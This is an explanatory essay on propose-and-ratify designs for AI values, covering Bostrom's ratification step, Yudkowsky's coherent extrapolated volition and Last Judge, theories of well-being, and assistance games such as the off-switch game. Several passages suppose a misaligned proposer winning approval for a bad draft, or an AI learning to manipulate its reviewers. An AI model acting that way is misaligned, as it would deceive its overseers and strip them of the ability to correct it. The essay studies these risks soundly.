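# Human Reactions to AI-Drafted Values: Evidence, Veto, or Both

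## The approval step and the charge that it is redundant

Some proposals for advanced artificial intelligence leave part of the choice of its values to the AI. In these propose-and-ratify designs, an AI system (the proposer) works out what people would value on reflection and writes a statement of those values (the draft). People then approve or reject the draft before it takes effect, a step called ratification. Critics hold that ratification is pointless because a trustworthy proposer does not need it and an untrustworthy one will get past it. Defenders answer that even a trustworthy proposer has something to learn from the people it asks.

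Suppose a group of hospitals has an AI draft principles for the care of dying patients who can no longer speak for themselves. The AI is given patient records, interviews with families, the relevant law and books on medical ethics. One rule in its draft is that staff should put comfort ahead of prolonging life once a patient has no realistic chance of regaining awareness. Nurses, patients and relatives then read the draft and respond.

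### Why have an AI write the draft

The hospitals could instead appoint a committee to write the principles. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) sets out the case against doing this for a very powerful AI. He observes that no ethical theory has majority support among philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong, and that people in medieval Europe thought it respectable to watch a prisoner die under torture. Anyone who sets an AI's final values today will probably lock in some grave mistake. Even a committee that picked the right theory would still have to work out how to apply it. If it agreed on "minimise suffering", it would have to decide whether a sedated patient suffers, whether the family's grief counts, and how a day of lucid pain compares with a week of sleep.

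Ten years earlier, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related point in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He represents human values as a sum of components U₁(x), U₂(x), U₃(x) and so on, one for each of hundreds of drives. People who write ten commandments for an AI transfer, at best, rough copies V₁ to V₁₀ of the first ten components. Differences between V₁ and U₁ cause some harm, but far more harm results because the AI completely disregards U₁₁ onward. Yudkowsky concedes that human psychology does not run on utility functions, and the sum is only an illustration, but it shows how omissions can make a short list of good principles go badly wrong.

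His alternative was to have the AI estimate people's extrapolated volition, meaning what they would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more as they wish to be. Bostrom calls the wider strategy indirect normativity. The designers state an abstract condition that any acceptable standard must meet, and the AI looks for a concrete standard that meets it. Bostrom bases this strategy on a "principle of epistemic deference", by which we should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible because its beliefs are, on most topics, more likely to be true than ours. A reader who fully accepts that principle may well wonder why people who could not be trusted to write the values should get to review them.

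### Bostrom's item "Ratification"

Bostrom nevertheless lists ratification as one of four basic design choices for a superintelligence, along with the content of its goals, its rules for making decisions and its starting assumptions about evidence. His example involves a "sovereign", an AI that would act in the world on its own to carry out humanity's extrapolated volition. Before switching it on, the designers build an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, and ask it what the sovereign would do. The oracle returns a forecast with pictures of the future, the number of sentient beings, their best, worst and average well-being, and the life stories of a few individuals picked at random. It also flags matters that the operator would not have thought to ask about. If the forecast shows a ruined world, the designers scrap the code and try something else.

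The hospital equivalent would be a forecast of how staff would handle a year of deaths under the draft. A review board that liked the rule about comfort might find, in the tenth predicted case, that staff withdrew a ventilator while the patient's son was an hour away.

Bostrom also sees drawbacks to the preview. Rival factions may accept a procedure while each expects it to vindicate them, then reject it once they can read the verdict. A sponsor who sees every sacrifice that morality requires may lose the will to go on. Reviewers who can return any draft they dislike may shape the future to fit their present tastes, leaving no room for surprise or growth. He still favours the preview, but would give the reviewer only a simple veto, usable a few times before the project ends.

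Yudkowsky had worried about the same thing. He asked whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagined an American of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He tentatively proposed a "Last Judge", a person chosen for tolerance who looks at the outcome and returns one bit, go or stop. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," he wrote. He would allow the programmers about three attempts, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online AI alignment reference, illustrates the dilemma with ancient Greeks who build such a machine. If they look at its output, they are appalled by the lack of glorious deaths in battle and tempted to override it, but if they virtuously refuse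 to look, an unforeseen flaw may turn their world into paperclips.

These dangers differ greatly in severity. A sponsor who demands a larger share of the future does damage, but nobody who thought the AI might destroy the world would give up a working safeguard to avoid that damage. So the preview is worth having if it works, but critics argue that it does not.

### The charge

Critics in online discussions of AI safety usually make the point in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it runs as follows.

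1. A proposer is either aligned or misaligned.
2. If it is aligned, its draft is right whether or not anyone approves it.
3. If it is misaligned, it will obtain approval for a bad draft anyway.
4. So approval adds nothing in either case.

The need to choose what reviewers see seems to support premises 2 and 3 together. A draft that governs thousands of cases has more consequences than any reviewer can read, so the proposer has to select which ones to show. If it can pick out the morally important consequences, it already understands what the reviewers were there to contribute. If it cannot, or will not, the reviewers get a harmless-looking summary and approve it.

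The problem is the word "aligned". In premise 1, it seems to describe what the system is trying to do. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) uses it in that sense, counting an AI as aligned if it aims to maximise the values and preferences of all humans. Premise 2 requires much more than this aim, namely that the draft is already correct.

A proposer with good aims can still draft the wrong rule, as the hospital AI shows. Suppose its records show that many families asked staff to keep a ventilator running for one more day. Those families may have been unable to accept the prognosis, or they may have wanted a brother or a daughter to arrive in time and thought the patient would have wanted that too. The records fit both explanations because nobody wrote the reason down. A proposer wholly devoted to serving patients could settle on the first explanation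 and write the comfort rule with no exception for relatives on their way.

A critic could repair premise 2 by defining "aligned" as "already correct", which makes the premise true by definition. But "misaligned" then covers every proposer whose draft contains an error, including the well-meaning one at the hospital, and premise 3 becomes hard to believe. A proposer that does not want approval for its own sake has no motive to hide the rule that families would reject. It would show them the rule, and some of them would object. Families might still miss the problem and approve the draft. But if a misaligned proposer only may obtain approval, rather than will, it does not follow that approval adds nothing.

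The argument about summaries relies on a similar unsupported inference. An AI can know that a consequence matters to people without knowing how much it matters or which way they would decide. The hospital AI may be quite sure that families care about being present at a death and still not know whether they would accept a day of distress for the patient in order to be there.

### The evidence reply

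Once aim and correctness come apart, defenders of ratification have an argument of their own.

1. Whether a draft is right depends on what the people concerned would want on reflection.
2. A proposer can be aligned in aim without knowing what that is.
3. People's reactions to a draft carry information about it that the proposer lacks.
4. So a proposer that is aligned in aim has reason to ask people, and to revise the draft in light of their answers.

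Some writers reject the first premise. Bostrom considers an AI whose goal is to do what is morally right, even where people's extrapolated wishes point elsewhere. The essayist Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, wants AIs to pursue whatever is objectively best, if anything is, and warns that people who hear correct moral answers may not believe them. If the proposer has that goal, a family's rejection is evidence about the family but perhaps very little evidence about what is right. The disagreement is limited, however, because if there are no objective moral truths, Bentham's Bulldog would have the AI follow a compromise among the views that people would reach after reflection, which restores the first premise. Even someone who firmly believes in moral truth can hold that the right way to treat a dying man depends partly on what he wanted.

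Premise 2 is the safest of the three. Bostrom's superintelligence starts with only estimates of humanity's extrapolated volition and has a strong practical reason to improve them. His examples of how it might do so are studying human culture and psychology, scanning brains, and reasoning about how people would behave if they knew more, but they don't include showing people a draft and listening to the response.

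That omission points to the weak spot, premise 3, which holds that reactions contain something a very capable AI could not get by other means. A reader challenged this idea in a comment on *Human-AI Complementarity* by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues (2024), a post on human oversight of AI. The reader argued that a committee reviewing an AI's proposals is a physical system, so an AI that is good at predicting physical systems can predict the committee's verdict and use the prediction as its feedback. If the prediction is accurate, on this argument, the meeting is unnecessary. Sophie Bridgers replied that somebody still has to find out whether the AI's predictions are accurate, which takes human input of some kind.

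Both of them have a point, but Bridgers's answer does not save premise 3. It gives the hospital managers a reason to hold the consultation, because they cannot tell from outside how accurate the AI's predictions are. However, if the AI could predict every family's response perfectly, it would learn nothing from the responses, so the evidence reply holds only while the proposer's predictions are imperfect. How long they will remain imperfect is partly an empirical question and partly a question about extrapolated volition itself.

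Premise 3 also faces the opposite difficulty. People react to what is in the draft, so a proposer that has overlooked a value entirely may leave out the passage that would have drawn a useful objection. If the draft never mentions the timing of a death, a bare yes or no from the families will not reveal that timing matters to them. An objection in their own words might, since a daughter can bring up her absent brother unprompted. A proposer therefore learns most when it knows which subjects to raise but not how to settle them, or when people are free to raise subjects themselves.

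### Evidence, veto and authority

If the reply is right, the proposer has reason to ask and revise, but it doesn't follow that a rejection stops anything. The hospital AI could hear the daughter's objection, shift its estimate a little, and still put the original rule into effect. Whether that would be acceptable depends on which of three purposes her "no" serves.

When a person approves or rejects an AI's draft of human values, the AI can use the answer as evidence to update its estimate of what people value. The answer can also work as a veto, in which case a rejection stops the draft whatever the AI then believes. As an exercise of authority, the answer counts because it is the person's to give, even if the AI learns nothing from it and it prevents no disaster.

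Writers on the subject often run evidence, veto and authority together. Arbital describes the benefit of looking at the machine's output as better training of the system or a check that nothing has gone horribly wrong, which combines evidence and veto in one phrase. All three appear in Yudkowsky's essay. When a correspondent worries about inalienable rights, Yudkowsky replies that the AI "has to ask you", since your sense of such rights is not recorded anywhere else. Your answer is evidence, although the AI could get it from a model of your mind, without any conversation. The Last Judge holds a veto. Yudkowsky's remarks on friendship give the person authority. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, and no politician may claim to follow Fred's true wishes over Fred's protest. Yudkowsky meant this as a rule for how humans treat each other, and he thought that powerful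 AI called for different precautions.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) puts the authority role in political terms. When an assistant refuses to buy meat because of its built-in constraints, the people who chose those constraints are imposing standards on its user that she does not accept. By the same reasoning, the comfort rule could be wise and still impose other people's values on a dying stranger. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that this matters so much. He writes that on a number of plausible views, the quality of the decisions is what matters, and that societies already leave most decisions to representatives and keep children from voting.

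### The half of the charge that remains

The evidence reply concerns proposers with aligned aims. For a proposer with some other aim, premise 3 of the charge still stands, and consultation may even make matters worse. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* distinguishes what an AI knows about people's preferences (R) from what it knows about their policy (π), which is how they will actually behave, and their irrationalities (p). The paper concludes that, other things equal, an AI still in development is safest when it knows as much as possible about R and as little as possible about π and p, because an AI that can predict people's reactions knows how to manipulate them. A family's response to a draft is behaviour, so it reveals π directly and R only by inference. Each round of consultation therefore also shows the proposer which wordings people accept.

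The problem would remain even if the proposer were honest. *How to solve deception and still fail* argues that an AI trained on plenty of human feedback can produce a bad plan that people approve, even though the plan is not deceptive in the narrow sense. The hospitals also can't count on knowing which kind of proposer they have while they are consulting. The 2022 paper defines alignment by aim, but it treats an AI that is still learning human values as unaligned because the AI is not yet fully motivated by them. Families who respond to early drafts would therefore be teaching a system whose aim is still unsettled.

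## What extrapolated volition needs from actual people

The hospital AI could not tell from its records why families had asked to keep a ventilator running for one more day. It might have to ask them, or it might be able to infer their reasons from a good enough model of how such families think. Whether it has to ask depends partly on what goes into an extrapolated volition, and Yudkowsky's 2004 essay is fairly specific about that.

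### The box and the diamond

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is for A, but his volition is for B, because he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was. We could also say that Fred will be disappointed when he opens A, that he will later wish he had picked B, or that he wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along. The example feels easy because all these descriptions give the same answer. They can give different answers in other cases, since a person may be content with something she would have turned down if she had known more.

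Nobody can observe a person's volition directly, so the AI needs a procedure for working it out, which Yudkowsky calls the "dynamic". In his example, the procedure uses knowledge about a man named Fred, either a complete readout of his brain or an approximate model of his mind, and knowledge about the world, such as the location of the diamond he wants. It then produces an interpretation of what Fred wants. The essay describes the step in between only as "something complicated". Yudkowsky warns that calling a procedure a dynamic does not make it work, since a program could replace Fred with a potted plant and interpret the waving of its leaves.

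The procedure extrapolates people in four directions, two of which are knowing more and thinking faster. Fred, for example, would know more if he learned where the diamond is. Thinking faster also covers thinking longer and better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a simpler method that uses three ropes and a teddy bear.

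People in the extrapolation would also be more the people they wished they were. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. In fact, Fred hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves it out of Fred's volition. People would also have "grown up farther together". The AI has to model how they argue with and influence one another, because a person who reached every conclusion alone would be a poor guide to anyone's wishes. The word "coherent" refers to a further condition, that the AI acts only where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree strongly enough.

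Arbital's later account of extrapolating an individual's volition describes what the person would want with more knowledge, more arguments considered, more self-knowledge and some added self-control. The entry concedes that adding self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control which others.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky names several ways an extrapolated volition can be hard to act on. He calls his measures of them ad hoc and expected to replace them, but they help interpret what people do when they read a draft.

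In Yudkowsky's account, spread is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated volition is. Fred may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody can compute. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would not want the banana if he got it and would complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as she is now, and how firm the steps leading to it were. Her actual decision is at zero distance. At short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained. At medium distance, she would need extended education and argument, after which the answer would seem obvious in retrospect. At long distance, she would find it incomprehensible rather than outrageous.

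This definition of distance depends on how an explanation would go, so explaining a draft to people is a way of measuring it. Suppose the hospital draft lets staff withhold antibiotics when a dying patient catches pneumonia. If a daughter hears that treatment would only prolong the dying and agrees at once, that suggests short distance. If she agrees after several evenings of talking with a palliative nurse, and then can't see how she ever thought otherwise, that suggests medium distance. Few hospital rules ought to lie at long distance. The essay's example of long distance is a hunter-gatherer version of Fred who has never heard of artificial intelligence. Someone consults his volition about how to program one. He would need years of education before he could answer, and different possible Freds would write different programs. Even so, Fred as he is now would not want anyone to build a machine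 that covered the solar system in paperclips.

These readings all assume that the AI has extrapolated correctly. Fred would have agreed at once to a draft that mistakenly gave him box A, so ready agreement can mean either that a draft is correct and at short distance or that it repeats a mistake its readers share. A long argument can persuade someone of the truth or just wear her down, and a reader may be baffled because the text is beyond her or because it is nonsense.

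An outright objection is even harder to interpret. Someone who objects understands the draft well enough to dislike it, so she is probably not facing a long-distance volition, but she has not readily agreed either. Either the AI got her volition wrong, or it got it right and she would agree after more argument. The AI can't tell which from her objection alone. It can explain further and see whether she still objects, but this takes as long as educating her does, and the result means little if the AI did the persuading. A nurse with no stake in the draft would be a better teacher than the AI.

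Spread and muddle don't show up in a single answer. To look for muddle, the AI could show a family both a rule and its opposite. A family that rejects both may be muddled, or it may want a third rule that nobody has offered. To look for spread, the AI would have to ask the same question again on another day, or after a different conversation, and see how much the answer changes.

### Americans of 1800

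Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines how Americans of 1800 would object to the year 2000. Abolitionists who recoil from interracial marriage might even wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. Others would complain that federal law had forced on every state a few white people's opinion about who counted as a person. Films and scantily clad dancers would upset some of them too. He concludes that, because things will get better, something about the far future is guaranteed to horrify people living now.

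If he is right, a correct draft and a terrible one will both horrify readers, so horror alone is weak evidence about whether a draft is correct. People's reasons are more useful. Take a man of 1800 who recoils from a marriage between a Black woman and a white man because he thinks nature made the races different kinds of being. His belief is false, and if he knew more he would drop it and probably his objection too. The complaint about federal power does not rest on a single false belief. Someone could know all the relevant facts and still care about who decides, while weighing that against the freedom of millions of enslaved people. An AI that recorded only that each man objected would miss his reasons, which it most needs to know.

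The example also favours the future because its readers live there. They already know that abolition was right, so they read the abolitionist's disgust as an error that further reflection would cure. Arbital cautions against treating later opinion as extrapolated volition, because many changes are not improvements. An AI that asked what a civilisation would think in a thousand years might find that everyone had accidentally blissed themselves out while trying to modify their own brains. A reviewer in 1800 would be right to recoil from that future, but he might feel the same revulsion at the one in the example.

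With a veto, then, reviewers in 1800 could have blocked the values of 2000. An AI that treated their reactions as evidence could have noted which of their beliefs led them to object, and gone ahead. It could also abuse that freedom, or simply be overconfident, because an AI that trusts its own extrapolation can blame any objection on ignorance. One safeguard would be to require an AI that attributes an objection to a false belief to predict, in advance, that people who lose the belief will drop the objection. If they learn the truth and still object, that is evidence that the AI misread them.

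### Counting "no" more readily than "yes"

Yudkowsky proposed that the procedure should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" He would require much more agreement to steer people into a narrow set of futures than to rule a narrow set out, because steering removes most of their options. He would also let distance, spread and muddle weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's unimaginably distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can follow. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. The strength and clarity of a wish also matter, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

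The rule does not directly apply to ratification. The "no" in the cheesecake case comes from extrapolated future selves who warn the living about what they will regret, while the "no" from 1800 comes from living people who dislike where their descendants end up. Some of the reasoning still applies, because people can usually consider another draft after wrongly rejecting one, but may be stuck with a draft they wrongly approve. That assumes waiting does little harm, whereas a "no" to abolition in 1800 kept people enslaved.

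Yudkowsky soon demoted the rule to an optional feature of some later society, in a passage added to the same essay. He feared that if every large change needed so much agreement, humanity might never get away from the programmers' first attempt.

Yudkowsky had another reason to take recoil seriously. Some people worried that most of humanity is selfish and that its extrapolated wishes would be ugly. He answered that such a critic is imagining an outcome and then saying "Yuck", and that extrapolation works through the part of a person that says "Yuck", not the part that imagines the outcome. This is a reason to show people a draft instead of asking them for principles. A patient's daughter might never think to write a rule about the timing of a death, but she can recoil from a predicted case in which staff withdraw the ventilator while her brother is an hour away. Her reaction comes from the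 faculty that the AI is trying to extrapolate. It is also untrained, like the reaction that made abolitionists recoil from a marriage.

### Predicted reactions in place of real ones

The main objection to using extrapolated volition to defend ratification is that the procedure needs facts about people but does not obviously need people to do anything. An AI with a good enough model of the daughter's brain could predict her "Yuck", just as the reader of Bridgers's post said an AI could predict a committee's verdict.

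The 2004 essay strongly supports the objection. Yudkowsky pictures modeling each mind in as much detail as the task requires, to approximate the opinions a person would hold after having new knowledge inserted into their mind, thinking for a year, and growing up for another fifty. He wants the question framed so that its answer is a simple fact, which the AI can estimate like any other. If people scream, he writes, the rules change, and if they will predictably scream later, the rules change now. A predicted scream therefore has the same effect as a real one, but the rules change before anyone gets hurt.

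Yudkowsky even argued against consultation. When asked what should happen if someone disagrees with the extrapolated volition, he guessed that an AI would do harm by arguing with humanity, or even by showing its reasoning. He thought people should invent their own philosophies. If they got used to consulting their extrapolated volitions, the AI might one day find that they knew no way to answer a moral question except to ask the AI. At the hospital, families who read a polished draft before they have thought about dying may never form the opinions that the AI was supposed to learn from.

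Bridgers answered that somebody has to check the predictions, and Yudkowsky's safety precautions depend on such a check. If machines cannot predict human moral judgments, he expects the project to "fail early, visibly, and harmlessly" when the procedure detects this. It can do so only by comparing its predictions with judgments people have actually made. He also offers a rough general rule against trusting any component until you have seen that it works better than you do.

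Checking the AI's predictions may not require many real reactions. The hospitals could compare the predictions with the answers of two hundred families and, if the two agreed closely, stop asking about cases of that kind, since each further answer would teach the AI less. But a good record on ventilators would not show that the AI can predict how families feel about sedating a patient who is frightened but in no pain. Each new kind of question would need its own check, and a draft of values for a very powerful AI would raise a great many of them.

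A more serious limit is that the answers of two hundred families show only whether the AI can predict what they think now. The draft is supposed to capture what they would think after learning and reflecting more, which nobody can observe directly. An AI could have perfectly predicted the disgust of every abolitionist in 1800 and still have been wrong about how fifty years of reflection would change it.

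Part of this gap can be tested. If the AI predicts that families will withdraw an objection after spending a day on the ward, some families can spend a day there and then be asked whether they still object. Such checks work for short distances and the nearer part of medium distance. They don't work for long distance, where by definition the people concerned would find the answer incomprehensible. Real reactions are therefore a poor test of bold extrapolations, which most need testing.

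Yudkowsky thinks prediction could never become perfect, at least for individuals. Quantum events make some of what people do unpredictable in principle. A detailed enough simulation of a person might also be a person, and an AI that has to avoid creating one may have to use less accurate models. He worries that this restriction could bias the results, or prevent any result on some moral questions, such as which simulations count as sentient.

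Whole populations may be easier to extrapolate than individuals. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would, on a perfect extrapolation, agree with some proposition, and thinks this might be enough for "emergency first aid". Even very crude models might get some things right. If so, actual people have most to add on close questions and in individual cases, and a rule for the care of the dying has to handle many of both.

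### A clue or a condition

Philosophers of well-being have a similar dispute about what a person's own responses contribute to her good. On a full-information account, what is good for someone is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood her options, including what it would be like to live them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives everyday examples of why her present wishes are not enough to determine her good. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart even though the marriage is bound to fail, and someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it but would love it if she tried it.

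Peter Railton defended an account of this kind in "Facts and Values" (1986). In "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), Lewis proposed that a thing is a value exactly when people in ideal conditions would be inclined to value it. As Sobel reads him, those conditions require a perfectly accurate imagination but not knowledge of every fact. For both Railton and Lewis, a person's actual response is evidence. If she has never tasted pineapple, her indifference to it is weak evidence of what she would want if she had, and we could ignore it if we had better evidence.

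Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and that a fully informed version of someone may care about quite different things (reviewed in Norlin 1995). Consider a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To grasp how this feels to them, her informed self needs empathy, which the woman may not have. That self's advice may then leave her cold, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self recommends it. If Rosati is right, the woman's response to the advice is a condition on what can be good for her.

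Rosati has in mind "ordinary optimal conditions", in which the person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information, so not every passing mood counts.

Rosati also doubts that a fully informed adviser is possible. To compare a life of sympathy with a life of resolute obtuseness, the adviser would have to appreciate each fully, which would require being a different sort of person for each. Anyone changeable enough to do both might lack the settled character needed to prefer one. Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. According to the review, Rosati's arguments also count only against accounts that demand complete information. An account based on what a person would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing might satisfy Rosati.

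Rosati's condition limits how far a proposer's extrapolation can move from the actual person. A volition that could never engage her would not be her good, no matter how many well-supported steps led to it. Yudkowsky partly shares this concern. He can imagine turning the world over to an incomprehensible volition, but he would want a comprehensible reason for doing so, because otherwise he finds it hard to remember why he cares.

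Real reactions are also better evidence when the standpoint that counts is closer to the actual person's. On Rosati's view, a daughter who has slept and read the prognosis is close to that standpoint, but she would not be if a phone call had just woken her at three in the morning. Still, the condition does not require asking her, because whether something could engage her is a fact about her that a sufficiently good model might predict.

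### Why idealise at all

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, argues against improving people before consulting them. He compares this to repairing a watch, which makes sense because the correct time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, nobody would have that reason to repair the watch. Likewise, if a person's desires determine what is good for her, it is unclear why anyone should correct them first. And if the corrections make her a more reliable judge, there must be something independent for her to judge. Enoch makes an exception for philosophers who openly aim to revise the ordinary concept of value.

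A comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post on the LessWrong forum, contains a possible defence of extrapolated volition. The commenter describes ideal-adviser theories as "metaphysical", since they are accounts of what being good consists in, and coherent extrapolated volition as epistemic. If it is only a method of finding things out, idealising is easy to justify. But the method comes with a companion theory. Arbital identifies what is right, for a given speaker at a given time, with the extrapolated volition of that speaker's brain. Anyone who accepts this theory has to answer Enoch's challenge to justify idealising.

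Sobel answers Enoch with the example of an ice cream tasting. People who want to find out which flavour someone likes best will cleanse her palate between samples and vary the order. They do this to give her an accurate impression of each flavour, and they need no prior view about which should win. A desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, a desire for something else, so it is reasonable to give her an accurate picture before counting her preference. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

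Sobel's answer works very well for the box and the diamond, because Fred wanted the box with the diamond in it, and telling him where it is doesn't change that desire. It works less well for the other directions of extrapolation. Making Fred less hateful does not give him a more accurate picture of Steve's death, so the justification has to be that Fred himself wants to be less hateful. But Fred also wants Steve dead. Sobel mentions an argument by the philosopher Michael Smith that such desire-based theories have no grounds for preferring a desire about one's desires to whichever desire is stronger. Most people would side with Fred's wish to be better, and they may be right, but their judgment doesn't come from knowing more facts.

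An improved Fred can't settle the matter, because someone must first say what counts as an improvement. Yudkowsky noticed this circularity and insists that the extrapolation start "from the foothills of your current self", using what a person already counts as wiser or better to take the next step. People must therefore supply the starting point, whether or not they ever see a draft.

Even from a fixed starting point, a person's reflection may take more than one route. A daughter who talks to intensive-care nurses before a chaplain might settle on one view of her father's last days, and on another if she talked to the chaplain first, even though she would have heard the same things by the end. This hardly matters if most reasonable routes lead to the same view. If they don't, there may be no single answer to what she would want on reflection. Her reaction would then have nothing to be evidence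 of, and the first premise of the evidence reply would fail on that point.

Yudkowsky accepts that different satisfactory starting definitions could lead to different stable results, and he would be content with any result that gave people a good place to live. Where the future depends on decisions humanity has not yet made, he wants the AI to keep options open and wait for people to decide. On such a question, even if the hospital AI correctly predicted what the daughter would choose, acting before asking her would mean that the AI had picked which of her possible views to follow.

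## When a human answer adds information: assistance games

Defenders of ratification claim that people's reactions carry information the proposer lacks. So far that claim has rested on examples. Assistance games, which are mathematical models of an AI helping a person, let us state the claim precisely enough to prove it in some situations and refute it in others.

In an assistance game, a human and an AI share the human's payoff, but the AI is uncertain what that payoff is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the definition that later work builds on. The game starts by randomly drawing an initial state of the world and a parameter θ, which determines how much the human would like each outcome. The human sees θ. The AI, which the paper calls the robot, does not, but both players know the probability of each value of θ before the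 draw. In each round, both players see the state of the world, act, and see each other's action. They then receive the same reward, which depends on the state, their actions and θ.

The robot shares the human's aim by construction because their payoffs are identical, but it starts out not knowing what that aim requires because it cannot see θ. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who worked on the definition, has built a general proposal for AI design on this combination. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) states its three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. People cannot necessarily articulate their values, as Russell points out in *Artificial Intelligence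 and the Problem of Control*, so nobody can simply write them down for the machine.

### Records and answers

If behaviour is the source of information, the hospital AI might need only its records. An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers someone's goals from a record of what she did, assuming that she pursued them efficiently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that efficient behaviour is often a poor demonstration. Someone who makes herself a quick cup of coffee does not show a watching robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot has sat too long on the hot plate.

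Their example uses paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches. Then the robot, working alone, makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose her θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she thinks only about her own two items, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her, because one of each would be worth 1. The robot began by treating every θ as equally likely and assumes she is maximizing the value of her own two items, so it now places θ between 0.5 and 1. Its average guess is 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she had made one of each, the robot would have concluded that she was indifferent and made 50 of each, worth 50. She would have lost 0.04 in the first round and gained 3.2 in the second.

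Like her two paperclips, the hospitals' records don't show how strong a preference was. A family that mildly preferred one more day on the ventilator made the same request as a family that desperately wanted it, and a clerk recorded both the same way. Neither family was trying to teach an AI anything, but people who know they are advising on a rule can choose answers that distinguish such cases.

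This advantage depends on people knowing how the AI will interpret them. It also depends on their knowing θ, which the model assumes. At the hospital, nobody has observed what she would want on reflection, so a model of ratification needs to allow for a human who knows only part of the answer. The simpler case is still the place to start, because it shows why an answer has any value.

### Proposing a plan and waiting

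*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a small version of propose-and-ratify, designed to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human, where U may be positive or negative. The robot does not know U but has beliefs about its likely values. It moves first, and can act at once, which gives both players U, or switch itself off, which gives both zero. It can also announce the action and wait, in which case the human either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of U, or switches the robot off, for zero.

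In the hospital example, the AI can put its comfort rule into effect, withdraw it, or submit it to the families and abide by their decision. Zero represents what happens without the rule. Waiting for the families' answer is full deference, because they decide whether the rule takes effect.

Suppose that the human is rational, meaning that she approves the action exactly when U is zero or more. (Both human mistakes and a robot that is already certain of U change the results, as a later section explains.) Write E for an average over the robot's beliefs and P for a probability. The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the expected payoff from waiting minus the expected payoff from the better of the other two options:

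Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

Each term inside the brackets compares waiting with one alternative. The second term compares it with acting at once. If the action would be good for the human, she approves it, so waiting and acting lead to the same result. If it would be bad, acting causes a loss that waiting avoids. Waiting is therefore better by the average size of the loss times the chance of a loss. The first term compares waiting with switching off. If the action would be bad, nothing happens either way. If it would be good, waiting secures a benefit that switching off gives up, so waiting is better by the average size of the benefit times the chance of a benefit.

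The robot's best alternative is the better of these two, so its incentive to wait is the smaller of the two terms. Neither term can be negative, because each is a probability times an average of positive amounts. Both are positive if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. In that case, waiting is strictly the best option, even if the robot is highly confident in its plan.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human whose decision is independent of U, as if she tossed a weighted coin. If she approves with probability p, waiting is worth p times the average of U, which never exceeds the better of acting and stopping. All the value of asking comes from the connection between her answer and what is good for her. Asking therefore has no value in a ratification meeting where people vote at random or as the chair tells them.

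*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Russell's *Human Compatible*. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value in that range equally likely. The average is 10, so Rob would book if it could not ask. If it asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. In the other 40% of cases, she declines and the payoff is zero. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, and the incentive to ask is 18 − 10 = 8. The formula gives the same result, since its first term is 18, its second is 20 × 0.4 = 8, and the smaller is 8.

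If Rob instead believes that the booking is worth between −10 and 90, it expects 40 from booking and 40.5 from asking. The range is as wide as before, but the incentive to ask has fallen from 8 to 0.5. For a range from −a to b, with b at least as large as a, Δ is a²/(2(a + b)). When the width of the range is fixed, Δ is proportional to the square of the worst possible loss, so cutting that loss to a quarter cut the incentive to a sixteenth.

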